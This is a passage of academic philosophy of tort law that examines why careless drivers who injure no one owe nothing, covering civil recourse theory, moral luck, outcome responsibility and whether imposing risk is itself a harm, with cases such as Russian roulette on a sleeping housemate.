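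Like Weinrib, they think deterrence theories cannot easily explain why there are no inchoate torts. (An economist could reply that a driver will be deterred well enough by the prospect of paying for any injuries he causes, provided he can pay.) The absence makes more sense if a lawsuit is a victim's response to what someone did to her. The public has reason to restrain a would-be murderer even if he injures no one, whereas a private claimant needs a grievance of her own. But this leaves open whether being endangered is the kind of grievance that supports a lawsuit.

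If the lawyer next argues that the heightened risk is itself the injury, Goldberg and Zipursky reply that negligence law imposes duties to take care not to cause full-blown injuries, such as a broken leg or cancer, rather than duties to avoid creating risks of them. An employer who exposes his workers to asbestos therefore does what his duty forbids only if one of them falls ill.

A borrowed book shows how such a duty could work. If you lend a friend a book and a flood destroys it through no fault of his, he has probably not wronged you, but he has if he ruins it by reading it in the bath. He seems to owe you a duty not to damage the book through carelessness. If he leaves it on a café table for an hour and finds it still there when he comes back, he has been careless, but he can return it in good condition, and it would be odd to ask him for money.

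There is also a practical case for defining the duty this way. Drivers make so many mistakes that they would constantly breach a duty not to create any unreasonable risk, usually without anyone noticing. We also care about the risk of a broken leg mainly because we care about broken legs. If the risk counted as an injury, a pedestrian who was later hit would seem to have suffered two injuries, and a court would have to avoid compensating her twice for one danger.

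These reasons weigh against treating every risk as an injury, but they are weaker when the danger is large and lasting, the defendant can measure it, and the claimant knows about it. A court could also avoid double payment by subtracting the earlier award from the later one.

The lawyer's third option is to claim for fear. Goldberg and Zipursky think the usual legal category, negligent infliction of emotional distress, is confused. In their view, courts should allow these claims, if at all, only when the fear comes from exposure to an objective threat of injury or disease. They compare such a claim to assault, though the comparison is imperfect because assault does not require real danger. A worker who inhaled asbestos might have a claim on this basis, but one frightened by a false report would not.

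### Medical monitoring as help for people in danger

Goldberg and Zipursky are more generous about medical monitoring. They would not award the cost of tests as damages, because no tort is complete, but they would have the court use its equitable powers, as it does when it grants an injunction, to order the defendant to fund the tests before any illness develops. This explains why courts are reluctant to award a lump sum, as the U.S. Supreme Court was in Buckley's case, since a lump sum looks like compensation for an injury the plaintiff has not suffered. An order to pay for tests as they fall due is a way of helping someone who is in danger.

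The order must still rest on a duty, since a court can't make a defendant pay for a stranger's scans simply because she needs them. The best candidate is a duty to aid people one has endangered. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who realizes that he has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to keep it from causing harm, even if he had no reason to expect the risk when he acted. A golfer who drives towards an empty green and then sees a player walk out of a bunker must shout a warning. An employer who has exposed his workers to asbestos can't remove the dust from their lungs, but he can pay for scans that would detect a disease while doctors can still treat it.

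The duty to aid fits well with the rest of Goldberg and Zipursky's account. The duty can arise from an innocent act, so a court can enforce it without deciding that the exposure was a wrong or that the risk was an injury. It also distinguishes the workers from the people in Fortune's street, who needed no help by the time anyone could have asked Fortune for it.

However, the duty supports less than some claimants want. Where no test can catch a disease early, it may require only a warning. It also doesn't explain why West Virginia requires claimants seeking medical monitoring to prove that the defendant's conduct was wrongful, since even a golfer who hit the ball without fault has to shout a warning. A court might reasonably require fault before imposing a large bill, but then the claim rests partly on the wrong in the original exposure.

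Geistfeld (2024), in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, defends monitoring on another basis. He sees no principled reason to prioritize existing physical harms over future ones, so he thinks a negligent defendant should pay for tests that would reasonably reduce the risk of future injury. He would subtract whatever the claimant's health insurance covers, to leave more of the defendant's money for people who are already ill. This partly answers Breyer's worry in *Buckley* that paying healthy claimants would leave too little for sick ones.

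### Why endangered people should not have recourse too

The monitoring argument supports some help for uninjured people whether or not anyone has wronged them. But many people think careless drivers wrong the people they endanger. If that is right, and victims of wrongs are entitled to recourse, the people in Fortune's street seem to be entitled to it now. Goldberg and Zipursky have to reject or qualify one of these premises.

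Civil recourse theorists could deny that Fortune wronged anyone, because the wrong in negligence is carelessly injuring someone. But defenders of this view usually recognize a duty to take care (which Ramakrishnan calls "non-injuriousness") as well as a duty not to injure people through carelessness ("non-injury"). On their view, only a breach of the duty of non-injury is a tort, but Fortune broke the duty of non-injuriousness, which he owed to the same people. This raises the question of why breaking it did not wrong those people.

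Ramakrishnan thinks the duty of non-injury is the stranger of the two, because it doesn't match any moral wrong people ordinarily recognize. He cites the legal scholar Stephen Smith, who considers such duties an ad hoc mixture of ideas inherited from medieval procedures, which were designed to provide remedies rather than guide conduct. The example of the borrowed book is some evidence that the duty is more familiar than Ramakrishnan thinks. But even after your friend has returned the book safely, you might also tell him that he shouldn't have left it in a café, and that complaint is about the risk he took.

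*Duty of Noninjury, Duty of Care, and Guidance Rules* (Gilboa 2024) argues that defining a duty partly by its consequences may weaken the idea of duty as an obligation to act in a certain way. Goldberg and Zipursky themselves describe tort law as a collection of "dos" and "don'ts", but a driver can only decide whether to watch the road, not whether a child will run into it. Goldberg and Zipursky can answer that a duty not to injure still gives guidance, since a driver who wants to comply with it knows that he should watch the road. This is true, but it doesn't explain why his failure to watch the road wrongs nobody until the child appears.

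A tort requires every one of its elements. In *The Wrong in Negligence*, Oberdiek (2021) challenges the inference that there is therefore no wrong until all of them are present. He agrees with Goldberg and Zipursky that a defendant is liable only for breaching a duty of care owed to the claimant, so one can accept most of their account of tort law and still think the wrong comes before the injury.

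Their other option is to accept that Fortune wronged the people in the street but deny that the law must recognize the wrong. Courts provide recourse for legal wrongs, and nobody thinks every moral wrong should be a legal wrong. You can't sue a friend for lying about why he missed your birthday. In their 2022 replies to critics of *Recognizing Wrongs*, Goldberg and Zipursky wrote that there are good reasons for legal wrongs to differ somewhat from moral ones. They had written earlier that courts leave some important interests unprotected, partly because of doubts about what a court can sensibly decide and partly for policy reasons.

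I think this is their best reply, and it justifies keeping most near misses out of court. Fortune's danger lasted seconds, he could not say whom he endangered, and a lawsuit would cost far more than it could achieve. But a missed birthday is a poor comparison in one respect, because the law already requires Fortune to take care around pedestrians and doesn't require anyone to attend birthdays. Adar and Perry therefore think the present rule is incoherent.

 

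The reply also makes the harm requirement depend on circumstances. An employer can identify the workers he exposes to asbestos, the danger may last for decades, and courts already estimate such risks in deciding whether he was negligent. If the only reasons for refusing a claim are practical, those reasons may not apply to him. A legislature could then create a tort of careless endangerment without departing from civil recourse theory. Under Zipursky's principle, victims are entitled to "some avenue" of recourse, so the remedy could be an injunction, a declaration or nominal damages where there is no loss to compensate.

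Ramakrishnan avoids the difficulty by denying that tort liability rests on having wronged the claimant. He thinks torts are rules that identify when a person must provide a remedy, usually because he is morally responsible for infringing someone's right against injury. On that view, Fortune could have wronged the people in the street without owing them damages, though he might still owe them something outside the law. Ramakrishnan suggests that someone who nearly kills two people, but could have foreseen endangering only one of them, may owe that person a fuller apology.

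None of the three main conceptions gives the people in the street a claim for damages, and each would have to change in a different way to give them one.

| Conception | Why they have no claim against Fortune | What would give them one |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment (early Coleman) | They have no wrongful loss to cancel, although he may have a wrongful gain | Showing that exposure to danger is itself a loss |
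| Correlativity (Weinrib and Ripstein) | He did not injure them or use anything of theirs, so he violated no right | Showing that they have a right against unreasonable danger |
| Civil recourse (Goldberg and Zipursky) | He did not commit a completed legal wrong against them | Legal recognition of careless endangerment as a wrong to the person endangered |

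## Luck in outcomes and responsibility for consequences

Weinrib, Ripstein and the civil recourse theorists accept that Fate may face ruin while Fortune owes nothing. Goldberg and Zipursky report in *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007) that critics of tort law, including Waldron and the legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, call this morally arbitrary.

1. Fate and Fortune were equally at fault, since each looked at the shoe sale instead of the road.
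2. Chance alone separates them. Neither could control whether the traffic ahead slowed down.
3. Chance should not determine what people owe.
4. So Fate and Fortune should owe the same.

The conclusion leaves open how much they should owe. If each owed $5 million, Hurt would get twice what he asked for, and if neither owed anything, he would bear the whole loss. People who accept the argument therefore tend to favour schemes in which every careless driver pays something.

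The worse of two drivers can also be the luckier one. Postema points out in *Search for an Explanatory Theory of Torts* that people guilty of much greater lapses than the defendant's may escape liability entirely. A man who drove down the same street with his eyes shut for a bet would owe nothing if he hit no one.

Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, are sympathetic to the argument but admit it is hard to state without begging the question. They discuss *Summers v. Tice* (1948), an American case in which two men carelessly fired guns toward a third, and one of them hit him. If the wrong is firing carelessly, both men committed it, and it seems odd that only one should pay. But someone who thinks the wrong is carelessly shooting a person will deny that the two men did the same thing.

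### Blame and debt

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the example of someone who carelessly leaves a bath running with a baby in it. As he runs back upstairs, he knows that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and that otherwise he has merely been careless. In such cases, Keating separates the question of how much we should blame a person from the question of whether he has to make amends to anyone.

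Philosophers disagree about whether luck should affect blame. David Enoch and Andrei Marmor think blame should depend only on what a person controls, so a driver who condemns himself more harshly because he hit someone is mistaken. Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, is reluctant to go that far, because an accident can make a driver more aware of the risks he ran. But Fortune, who hit no one, ran the same risks as Fate. If all Fate learns from the accident is how badly he was driving, we have no reason to think Fortune drove any better.

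We can decide what the two men owe without settling this dispute. Suppose two thieves each steal a sealed envelope and lose it in a river before opening it. One envelope held $20 and the other $2,000. The thieves are equally to blame, and only chance determined which envelope each took. But the thief who took the $2,000 owes a hundred times as much as the other, because his victim lost a hundred times as much. Hardly anyone would call this unfair to him.

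The same is true of Fate and Fortune. They may deserve equal blame, but Hurt has lost the use of his legs, while the people Fortune endangered have lost nothing that he could repay. The third premise is therefore too broad. It is plausible for punishment, which should match what an offender deserves, but not for compensation, which has to match the loss.

Liability for accidents could hardly depend on blame. Stephen Perry's *Responsibility for Outcomes, Risk, and the Law of Torts* (2001) starts from the observation that people who injure others unintentionally are not typically blameworthy. Fate's glance at a shop window deserves a few sharp words at most, so if he had to pay only in proportion to his blame, Hurt would get almost no compensation.

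One might object that Fate, unlike the thieves, meant no harm, and that it is cruel to ruin him for a moment's inattention. This has some force, but the objection is that his liability is out of proportion to his fault, and he could raise it even if Fortune had never existed. It is a reason to find a less ruinous way of paying for Hurt's injuries, not necessarily to treat the two drivers alike.

### Whether it is unfair to let chance count

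Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, thinks there is no coherent general objection to luck in moral judgment. We call something luck only by comparison with something we don't count as luck. Whether the traffic slowed was luck compared with whether the driver, Fate, watched the road. But Fate did not choose to be easily distracted either, or arrange for the shop to hold a sale that day. Someone who objects to every kind of luck must excuse the glance as well as the collision, which leaves no conduct to judge.

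Goldberg and Zipursky list several kinds of luck that affect liability in tort. A driver may be unlucky to have less skill than average, unlucky to hit a pedestrian, or very unlucky to hit one with an eggshell skull. A critic who objects only to luck in whether a driver hits someone needs a reason that applies to that kind of luck and not to the others.

A critic might have such a reason, for example that people should owe only for what they choose to do in whatever circumstances they face. Gardner shows that the role of luck in results is not enough to establish this narrower principle, but does not show that the principle is false.

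The English legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended luck in results by comparing action to betting. As Gardner explains the argument, we get credit when our actions turn out well, even if we were partly lucky, so it isn't unfair that we have to pay when they turn out badly. The law concentrates on the losses and the rewards mostly come from elsewhere, but the argument depends on people both gaining and losing from luck across social life as a whole. Fate has presumably looked away from the road on thousands of earlier trips and, like Fortune, got home without owing anyone anything.

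Honoré thus accepts that chance separates the drivers but denies that this makes their unequal debts unfair. One objection is that clumsier people will lose more often than they win. Honoré answered with what Gardner considers an implausibly optimistic view of how often ordinary people fail. Gardner thinks Honoré should have said that this is a different complaint, about holding everyone to the same standard of care, which would arise even if results never depended on chance.

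The size of the stakes is a more serious problem. Fate gains small conveniences from years of looking around while driving, but he could lose everything he owns. Most sensible people would refuse such a bet, even at fair odds, unless they could insure against losing.

In practice they usually can. Baker explains that nearly all American states require drivers to carry insurance. Careless drivers who injure nobody pay into the same funds as those who injure someone, so they share the cost of those injuries. The compulsory minimum is typically $25,000 for each injured person, though $100,000 has become a middle-class norm. Lawyers told researchers that even when damages exceed the policy, individual drivers almost never pay any of their own money. Fate's bankruptcy would therefore be unusual, but Hurt would probably collect far less than $5 million.

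Insurance thus moves some of the bad luck from the driver to the victim. It also fails to charge people for being careless, since careful drivers pay premiums too. According to Baker, insurance would remove luck from what drivers pay only if it covered their whole liability and based premiums on how they drove rather than on whether they had accidents.

Keating prefers to make large enterprises pay for the accidents their activities cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. A firm with a thousand vans can expect a fairly steady number of accidents each year and treat them as a cost of business. Making the firm pay would protect its drivers from ruin but would do little for a private motorist like Fate.

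Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, examined the assumption that a system of liability softened by insurance is just in itself. Insurance alone can't establish this. If the debt owed by Fate, the careless driver in Waldron's example, is unfair, having an insurer pay it makes the unfairness easier to live with but doesn't answer the objection.

### What Fate did and Fortune did not

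Honoré's other argument is that we would hardly be people if nobody could attribute the results of our movements to us. There would be bodies with minds, he thought, but they would have no history or character. A surgeon who needs some luck to save a patient has still saved him, and Fate likewise put a man in a wheelchair. Honoré called this connection between a person and a result "outcome responsibility". Fate has it and Fortune does not because of chance, but the two men still did different things.

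Honoré thought outcome responsibility created a legal debt only when combined with something else, such as fault or an especially dangerous activity. Ripstein raised the further doubt that results might matter to the story a person tells about his own life without affecting what he owes others. For example, a novelist may be proud of a bestseller that owed much to luck, but we can't infer anyone's duties from her pride.

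Gardner strengthened the argument by distinguishing duties to try from duties to succeed. You fulfil a duty to try by making the required effort, even if it doesn't work, but you fulfil a duty to succeed only if you bring about the result. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, a factory might have a duty to succeed in not poisoning its neighbours. It would breach that duty by poisoning them, even if it had taken every precaution.

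The tort of negligence combines the two, so a driver can avoid committing it either by taking care or by being lucky. Gardner describes the duty as one not to fail for want of trying. Fate broke that duty, but Fortune did not. The first premise is therefore true if it means the drivers were equally careless, but false if it means they broke the same duties.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have a duty to succeed, since success is never fully in our control. Gardner replies that trying makes no sense unless there is some reason to succeed. A driver who watches the road in order not to hit anyone must think there is a reason not to hit anyone. That reason can remain even when trying is pointless. Someone on a clifftop who sees a man drowning below and has no way to help him still has a reason to save him, which is why the situation is so horrifying.

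This is convincing about reasons, but Gardner admits that it does not quite prove that there are duties to succeed. He leaves doubters to explain why a reason to succeed could not also be a duty. In negligence, at least, the usual worry about fairness is weak, because anyone who takes reasonable care is safe from liability, and luck affects only which careless people are liable. Fate could reliably have avoided owing Hurt anything by watching the road. Nagel, whom Keating quotes, also thought that people may be responsible for what luck contributes if they contributed something themselves.

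Zipursky reaches a similar result by separating how much fault a person's conduct shows from whether an event was that person's doing. In one of his examples, a host asks a guest not to put a handmade ceramic bowl in the dishwasher, but the guest forgets and puts it in. If the bowl cracks, the guest has carelessly broken it. If a power cut stops the machine in time, he has been just as careless but has not broken the bowl, so nobody can hold him responsible for breaking it. Similarly, Hurt holds Fate responsible for injuring him, but Fortune injured no one, so nobody can hold Fortune responsible for an injury.

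On this view, the defendant answers for the act of carelessly injuring the claimant, whereas Honoré and Perry suggest that he answers for an outcome. Goldberg and Zipursky can therefore accept that the drivers were equally careless and that Fortune was merely lucky, but they deny that this makes the drivers responsible for the same thing. The bowl example supports them, since most of us would expect the guest to offer a replacement only if he broke the bowl.

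### Who should bear the loss

Perry starts from the loss. Hurt has already been injured, and he will have to bear the loss unless someone else has a reason to take it over. Excusing Fate because he was unlucky would leave the loss with Hurt, who was also unlucky but was not careless.

Perry uses Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility, which is narrower than causation, to find people who might have such a reason. In an example he takes from Honoré and H.L.A. Hart, a man sets fire to some bracken, perhaps carelessly. Just as the flames are about to die out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them and burns down the forest. The first man helped to cause the forest fire, but we would not ordinarily call it his doing. In later work, Perry held that a person is outcome-responsible for a harm he caused if he had the capacity to foresee and avoid it.

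Outcome responsibility still does not by itself create a duty to compensate. If two people are responsible for an accident and neither was at fault, Perry would leave the loss with whoever suffered it. If one of them was at fault, it is fairer for that person to bear the loss. If several people were at fault, possibly including the victim, they should share it in proportion to their fault. Fate could have foreseen and avoided the collision, and he was at fault in causing it, so he must pay.

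Perry does not count Fortune's fault, because it had no part in Hurt's injury. If fault alone were enough, there would be no obvious limit to the number of people who owed Hurt something, and every careless driver in the country might have to contribute.

Perry can accept the first two premises and reject the third. Chance has already produced a loss that someone has to bear, which is a good reason to prefer Hurt to Fate but a weaker reason to prefer Fortune to Fate. A fund to which all careless drivers contributed would also relieve Hurt of the loss, without ruining anyone. It is not absurd for thousands of drivers to share the cost of one accident, since they already do so through insurance.

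To leave Fortune out, Perry needs to show that causing a loss matters in a way that being equally careless without causing one does not. He relies partly on the attitudes we take towards our own actions. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that no bystander would feel, which Williams called agent-regret. Perry thinks moral argument can clarify attitudes like this one but can't justify them from the outside. People who share these attitudes may find this enough, but a critic who thinks the attitudes are confused will want a further argument.

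### Why Fortune owes nothing at all

These replies give good reasons why Fate should owe Hurt $5 million and Fortune should not. They don't show that Fortune owes nothing to anyone. He owes no compensation because he caused no loss, but that doesn't explain why he doesn't owe the people he endangered an apology, or the kind of token sum that a trespasser owes.

Zipursky's host might still be annoyed with a guest who ignored his request, even after finding the bowl intact. The guest would owe an apology to the host, not to the public. One could object that the guest handled the host's property against his wishes, whereas Fortune did not do that to the people in the street. That distinction may be right, but it depends on what rights people have, not on Fortune's luck.

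Some of Gardner's claims even suggest that Fortune wronged the people he endangered. Gardner describes the duty of care as a duty to try, and accepts that it is a legal duty, although breaking it is not by itself a tort. He also holds that you wrong a person whenever you fail to perform a duty you owe her. If Fortune owed the people in the street a duty to take care, it follows that he wronged them, because he did not try hard enough to avoid hitting them.

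Zipursky would leave such carelessness to regulations, such as speed limits, that the state enforces with fines. He allows that a legal system could authorize private people to enforce these rules, but they would then be acting for the state rather than seeking redress for an injury. This is sensible for a glance that lasted a few seconds, but it leaves open whether the people Fortune endangered have a complaint of their own. If being endangered were itself a harm, which Perry denies, Fortune would have caused losses too, and most of the replies would then support making him pay something.

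A critic who still objects to the role of luck might propose charging both drivers for the danger they created instead of the injury. Handfield and Pisciotta think this would reduce luck without removing it, because people have more control over the risks they impose than over the results, but not complete control. Suppose two drivers look away for three seconds at the same spot, a minute apart. When the second looks away, children are about to step out from behind a parked van, where neither driver could have seen them. If each driver pays for the actual danger, the second owes far more only because he passed a minute later.

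A court could avoid this by charging both drivers for the danger a reasonable person would have expected. But a driver whose route to work takes him past a school would still owe more for the same glance than one who commutes on an empty country road. Near misses also leave little evidence, so most careless drivers would never pay anything, and those who did would often be the ones somebody happened to see.

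## Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm

Most of the replies about luck assume that Fortune caused no loss. But if the fourth answer is right and being in danger is itself a harm, he caused harm as soon as he turned his head, and the people in the street already have a negligence claim against him.

Treating exposure to risk as a harm would also have a disadvantage for claimants. Under the old time limits that defeated the steel dressers in *Cartledge v. Jopling*, a worker's time to sue would start to run on the first day he was exposed to harmful dust, perhaps decades before he fell ill.

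### Danger and its effects

Philosophers isolate the question with cases of "pure" risk, in which the injury never happens and the victim never learns of the danger. In Bowen's *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022), a woman plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and she never does it again.

If the woman confessed in the morning, her housemate might be terrified, and might buy a lock or move out. Fear and expense are harms on any view, but they come from learning about the danger, and in the pure case the housemate never learns of it. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, similarly separates the claim that a risk is a harm from the claim that it has harmful consequences.

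A loss in property value is also distinct from the risk that prompts it, though the two can be confused. If chemicals leak from a depot, the house next door may lose $50,000 of its value before anyone falls ill, and its owner is plainly worse off. But the price depends on what buyers believe. A false rumour of a leak could lower it just as much, and a real leak won't lower it until people find out. The fright and medical bills for which courts sometimes allow claims are likewise separate from the risk itself.

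### One bullet in six chambers

Stephen Perry argued in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that exposing someone to a risk is not in itself a harm. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he attributed this to "the peculiar epistemic character of risk". The argument depends on the difference between epistemic risk, the chance of injury given the available evidence, and objective risk, the chance of injury regardless of what anyone knows.

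1. A harm leaves a person worse off in fact, whatever anyone believes about her situation.
2. Epistemic risk can be high when there is no real danger. If it were a harm, a danger that never existed could harm people.
3. Objective risk is usually understood as a relative frequency, meaning how often injuries happen in cases of a certain kind. Its size depends on which kind we choose.
4. We could avoid the choice by describing the case completely. But if the world is deterministic, so that earlier events fix everything that happens later, all cases that fit the complete description end the same way, and the chance of injury is either zero or one.
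5. A chance of one is an injury on its way, and a chance of zero is no danger at all. Neither is a risk that harms people who escape injury.

Suppose the housemate loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. On her evidence, the chance of a shot is one in six. But the bullet has stopped two chambers away from the hammer, so a friend who had looked into the cylinder would put the chance at zero. The sleeper's situation is the same whichever estimate we use. If the cartridge is a dummy and the housemate has no reason to suspect it, the epistemic risk is still one in six, although the gun cannot hurt anyone.

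Courts rightly judge carelessness by epistemic risk, because people can act only on the evidence they have. The housemate behaved appallingly even if the cartridge was a dummy. But the harm requirement concerns what happened to the claimant, not how the defendant behaved.

Objective risk does not give a clear answer either, because the frequency of a shot depends on which trigger pulls are counted. Suppose that one in six of all pulls after a spin fires a shot. In well-oiled revolvers, the bullet's weight may tend to carry the loaded chamber to the bottom, so that only one pull in twenty does. After a spin of exactly this force from exactly this position, no pull does. All three figures are correct, and nothing about the sleeper determines which one measures her harm. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) concluded that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor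 a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

The House of Lords faced a similar difficulty in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), which Bowen calls the paradigm case where the law needs to know whether risk is a harm. A boy injured his hip in a fall, a hospital took five days to diagnose the injury, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge thought that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding the disability, and awarded him a quarter of full damages. The 25% reflected uncertainty about how badly the fall had damaged his hip. The Lords held that this was a question of past fact to be decided one way or the other, and that the fall had probably already done too much damage for treatment to help, so they reversed the award.

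The fourth step does not apply if some events are truly random. Radioactive decay is the usual example, and a patient whom a hospital carelessly exposes to radiation may face a chance of cancer that would remain between zero and one even if we knew everything about the case. But whether someone would step in front of Fortune's car probably depended on where people were standing and what they had already decided to do. The argument is therefore more convincing for careless driving than for radiation.

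### An interest in safety

In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) defended the fourth answer. She argued that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on them lowers their welfare even if no injury follows. Rowe explains in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that Finkelstein means objective risk and supports her claim by appealing to preferences. Other things being equal, we prefer to have a chance of a benefit and to avoid a chance of harm. If having our preferences thwarted is bad for us, then an unwanted risk is bad for us.

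A lottery ticket makes it plausible that exposure to risk is itself a harm, though the example supports Finkelstein's claim about objective risk less than it supports the idea that epistemic risk matters. If someone tears up your ticket before the draw, you seem to have lost something, even if your number would not have come up. But you could also sell a losing ticket after the draw if nobody had seen the result yet, although it would no longer have any chance of winning. The ticket's price depends on what people know.

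The sleeper's ignorance is not a problem for Finkelstein's account, since things we don't want can happen without our finding out. Bowen objects that most people want to avoid danger only because they want to avoid injury. In one of his examples, a man hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes. The snow doesn't make his life any better, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Likewise, the sleeper wanted to be safe so that nobody would shoot her. Since nobody shot her, Bowen's reasoning implies that the danger didn't make her life any worse.

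Bowen allows that some people may want safety for its own sake. The housemate would then have harmed a sleeper who wanted safety for its own sake, but not one who merely wanted to stay alive, which is hard to believe. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, still defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, while acknowledging that the view is widely unpopular.

Perry's 2003 article gives a different reason for doubting that an interest in safety is enough to make risk a harm. Perry accepts that people have an interest in others not endangering them, but calls it a second-order interest because it matters as a protection for core interests such as life and health. We could keep adding interests of this kind. A pedestrian has an interest in Fortune watching the road, in Fortune's optician giving him the right glasses, and in the optician's college having taught the subject properly,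 but it would be strange to say that a bad lecture harmed her. Perry therefore thinks that only setbacks to core interests are harms, though he admits that he relies partly on intuition. He also thinks people can have rights that protect second-order interests, so his argument leaves open whether the housemate wronged the sleeper.

On Finkelstein's account, a risk can harm someone even if she gains from it. Suppose a taxi driver runs two red lights, although his passenger has not asked him to hurry. Running the lights gets her onto a flight she would have missed, and she reaches a job interview and gets the job. The driver has still harmed her if she did not want the risk.

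That is less odd than it sounds, because a benefit does not necessarily cancel a harm. Perry thinks a rescuer who can save someone's life only by breaking his arm still harms him, although the rescue may justify it. But the broken arm still hurts after the rescue. Once the taxi has arrived, the passenger has a job and no injury, and it is hard to find anything in her life comparable to the broken arm.

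### When the harm would begin

Rowe raises a further problem for the view that objective risk is a harm. Suppose Beth aims a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't know about it. The gun is connected to a lottery machine with twenty balls and will fire if the machine draws number 13. Beth starts the machine, and it draws another number. Anyone who thinks the risk harmed Adam has to explain when it did so.

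The risk could not have harmed Adam before Beth started the machine, because it did not yet exist. Nor could it have harmed him after a ball had come out, because the outcome was then settled. Any harm must therefore have occurred while the balls were tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes, can see then that number 13 will not come up. Rowe argues that someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, since it threatens him no more than an empty gun. If we reply that nobody can make such predictions, we are talking about the limits of our knowledge, and so about epistemic risk.

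In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that Rowe relies on the wrong account of objective risk. On Stefánsson's preferred account, the objective chance of an event is how strongly an ideal reasoner would expect it if she knew as much about the relevant facts as anyone could. The facts alone determine this chance, as they do the temperature, which can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner knows it. If a perfect predictor is possible and foresees that number 13 will not come up, the chance was zero and Adam was never at risk, so the example does not show that real risks are harmless. If perfect prediction is impossible, the risk may be real, and it might be worth paying to remove it.

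This answers Rowe's example, but it would help few claimants. The people in Fortune's street would have to show that even the best-informed observer possible, who knew where everyone was and how fast they were walking, would have thought that Fortune might hit one of them. Usually such an observer would have known that he would hit no one. Rowe also points out that people can rarely tell whether they are imposing an objective risk, or how large it is. A driver could not use this kind of risk to decide how to drive, and a court would struggle to measure it.

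### Traps and closed doors

John Oberdiek defends the fourth answer by appealing to autonomy. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people direct their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options. If someone sets a trap on a path, walking safely along it is no longer one of your options. You may take another route and never learn of the trap, but you had fewer safe choices than you thought. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can reduce their options in the same way, and that this is a harm even if it causes no physical injury.

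Unlike Finkelstein, he understands risk mainly in epistemic terms, as what a reasonable person would estimate from the evidence. Rowe objects that this kind of risk cannot interfere with anyone's options. In his version of Russian roulette, Beth aims a revolver at Adam on his bench. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On the evidence, Adam faces a one-in-six chance of being shot. A trap closes a path because it is really there, but the revolver holds no bullet, so Adam could sit on the bench in perfect safety.

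Oberdiek might answer that an option is acceptable only if it is reasonable to choose, and that what is reasonable depends on evidence. But Adam's evidence suggests that he is sitting on an ordinary park bench. Only Beth has evidence of danger, and it is unclear why her evidence should determine Adam's options. If Oberdiek relied on objective risk instead, he would face the same problem as Finkelstein.

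A 2013 review of Oberdiek's work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. Often the person in danger has as many choices as before, but one has become more likely to turn out badly. Fortune made the street slightly more dangerous to cross for a few seconds, but he did not close it, and the people in it still had plenty of safe things to do. If autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, briefly losing one may not affect it.

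The sleeping housemate is a harder case for Oberdiek than a walker who unknowingly avoids a trap, because she was not choosing anything at the time. Death would have ended all her choices, but Bowen points out that this shows only that the other housemate risked destroying the sleeper's autonomy, not that she diminished it. Bowen adds that babies do not yet make autonomous choices. If the harm of risk were a loss of autonomy, a game of Russian roulette in which the gun did not fire would harm a waking adult but not a baby.

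The taxi passenger is also a difficult case for Oberdiek. For a few minutes she had no safe way to travel in that taxi, but the driver's recklessness brought her a job and all the choices that came with it, so she gained options over the whole day. Oberdiek could still count the dangerous minutes separately, but he would have to explain why briefly losing safe options matters so much when she needed none of them.

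His argument works best when people know about the danger and change their plans because of it. The lodger who stays indoors because of the badly run rifle range has lost freedom, but that loss is a present effect of the danger, and we can recognize it as a harm without treating the risk itself as one.

### Being treated as a target

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, doubts that autonomy explains what is wrong with trying to kill someone. A person who survives an attempted murder would hardly complain that she had lost the option of moving to the left. Placani adds that shooting at someone in a coma does not reduce his freedom of movement.

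Placani makes the narrower claim that imposing a risk can sometimes both wrong and harm a person. The main cases are those where someone deliberately endangers another person without her consent, in order to harm her. Treating a person as a target means denying that she has the same moral standing as anyone else. Placani thinks this sets back her interest in dignity, which is important enough to count as a core interest even on Perry's view. The man who shoots at a woman asleep on a beach would therefore have harmed her, although he missed and she never found out.

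This account does fairly well on both tests. An insult, like slander, can damage someone's standing even if she never hears of it. A lucky gain does not cancel the insult. If the woman later learned what had happened and sold her story to a newspaper for $50,000, the man would still have treated her life as his to take.

Rowe replies that the insult does not depend on the risk. Beth treats Adam with the same contempt whether the revolver holds a bullet or a blank, so any harm to his dignity comes from what she is trying to do to him, not from his chance of being shot. Bowen thinks Placani has the explanation backwards. In his view, endangering people is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it. He also finds it odd that the risk of a falling tree could harm someone only if another person had imposed it, when being hit by the tree would harm her either way.

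Rowe's objection seems right, but Placani can still explain well why the woman on the beach has been badly treated. The explanation is much less useful in negligence, because Fortune was not aiming at anyone, and a glance at a shoe sale expresses very little about the people in the street. Placani allows that careless risks may sometimes damage dignity too, but does not try to identify which ones.

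### Counting the danger and the injury

All these accounts also have to explain what happens to the harm of being at risk when the injury occurs. Bowen imagines someone who exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock. If we value the harm of the shock at 100 and measure each risk by its expected harm, the risks alone harm them by 50 and 25. If both then receive the shock, adding the two kinds of harm gives totals of 150 and 125, although they have suffered the same shock and most people would say they had suffered equally.

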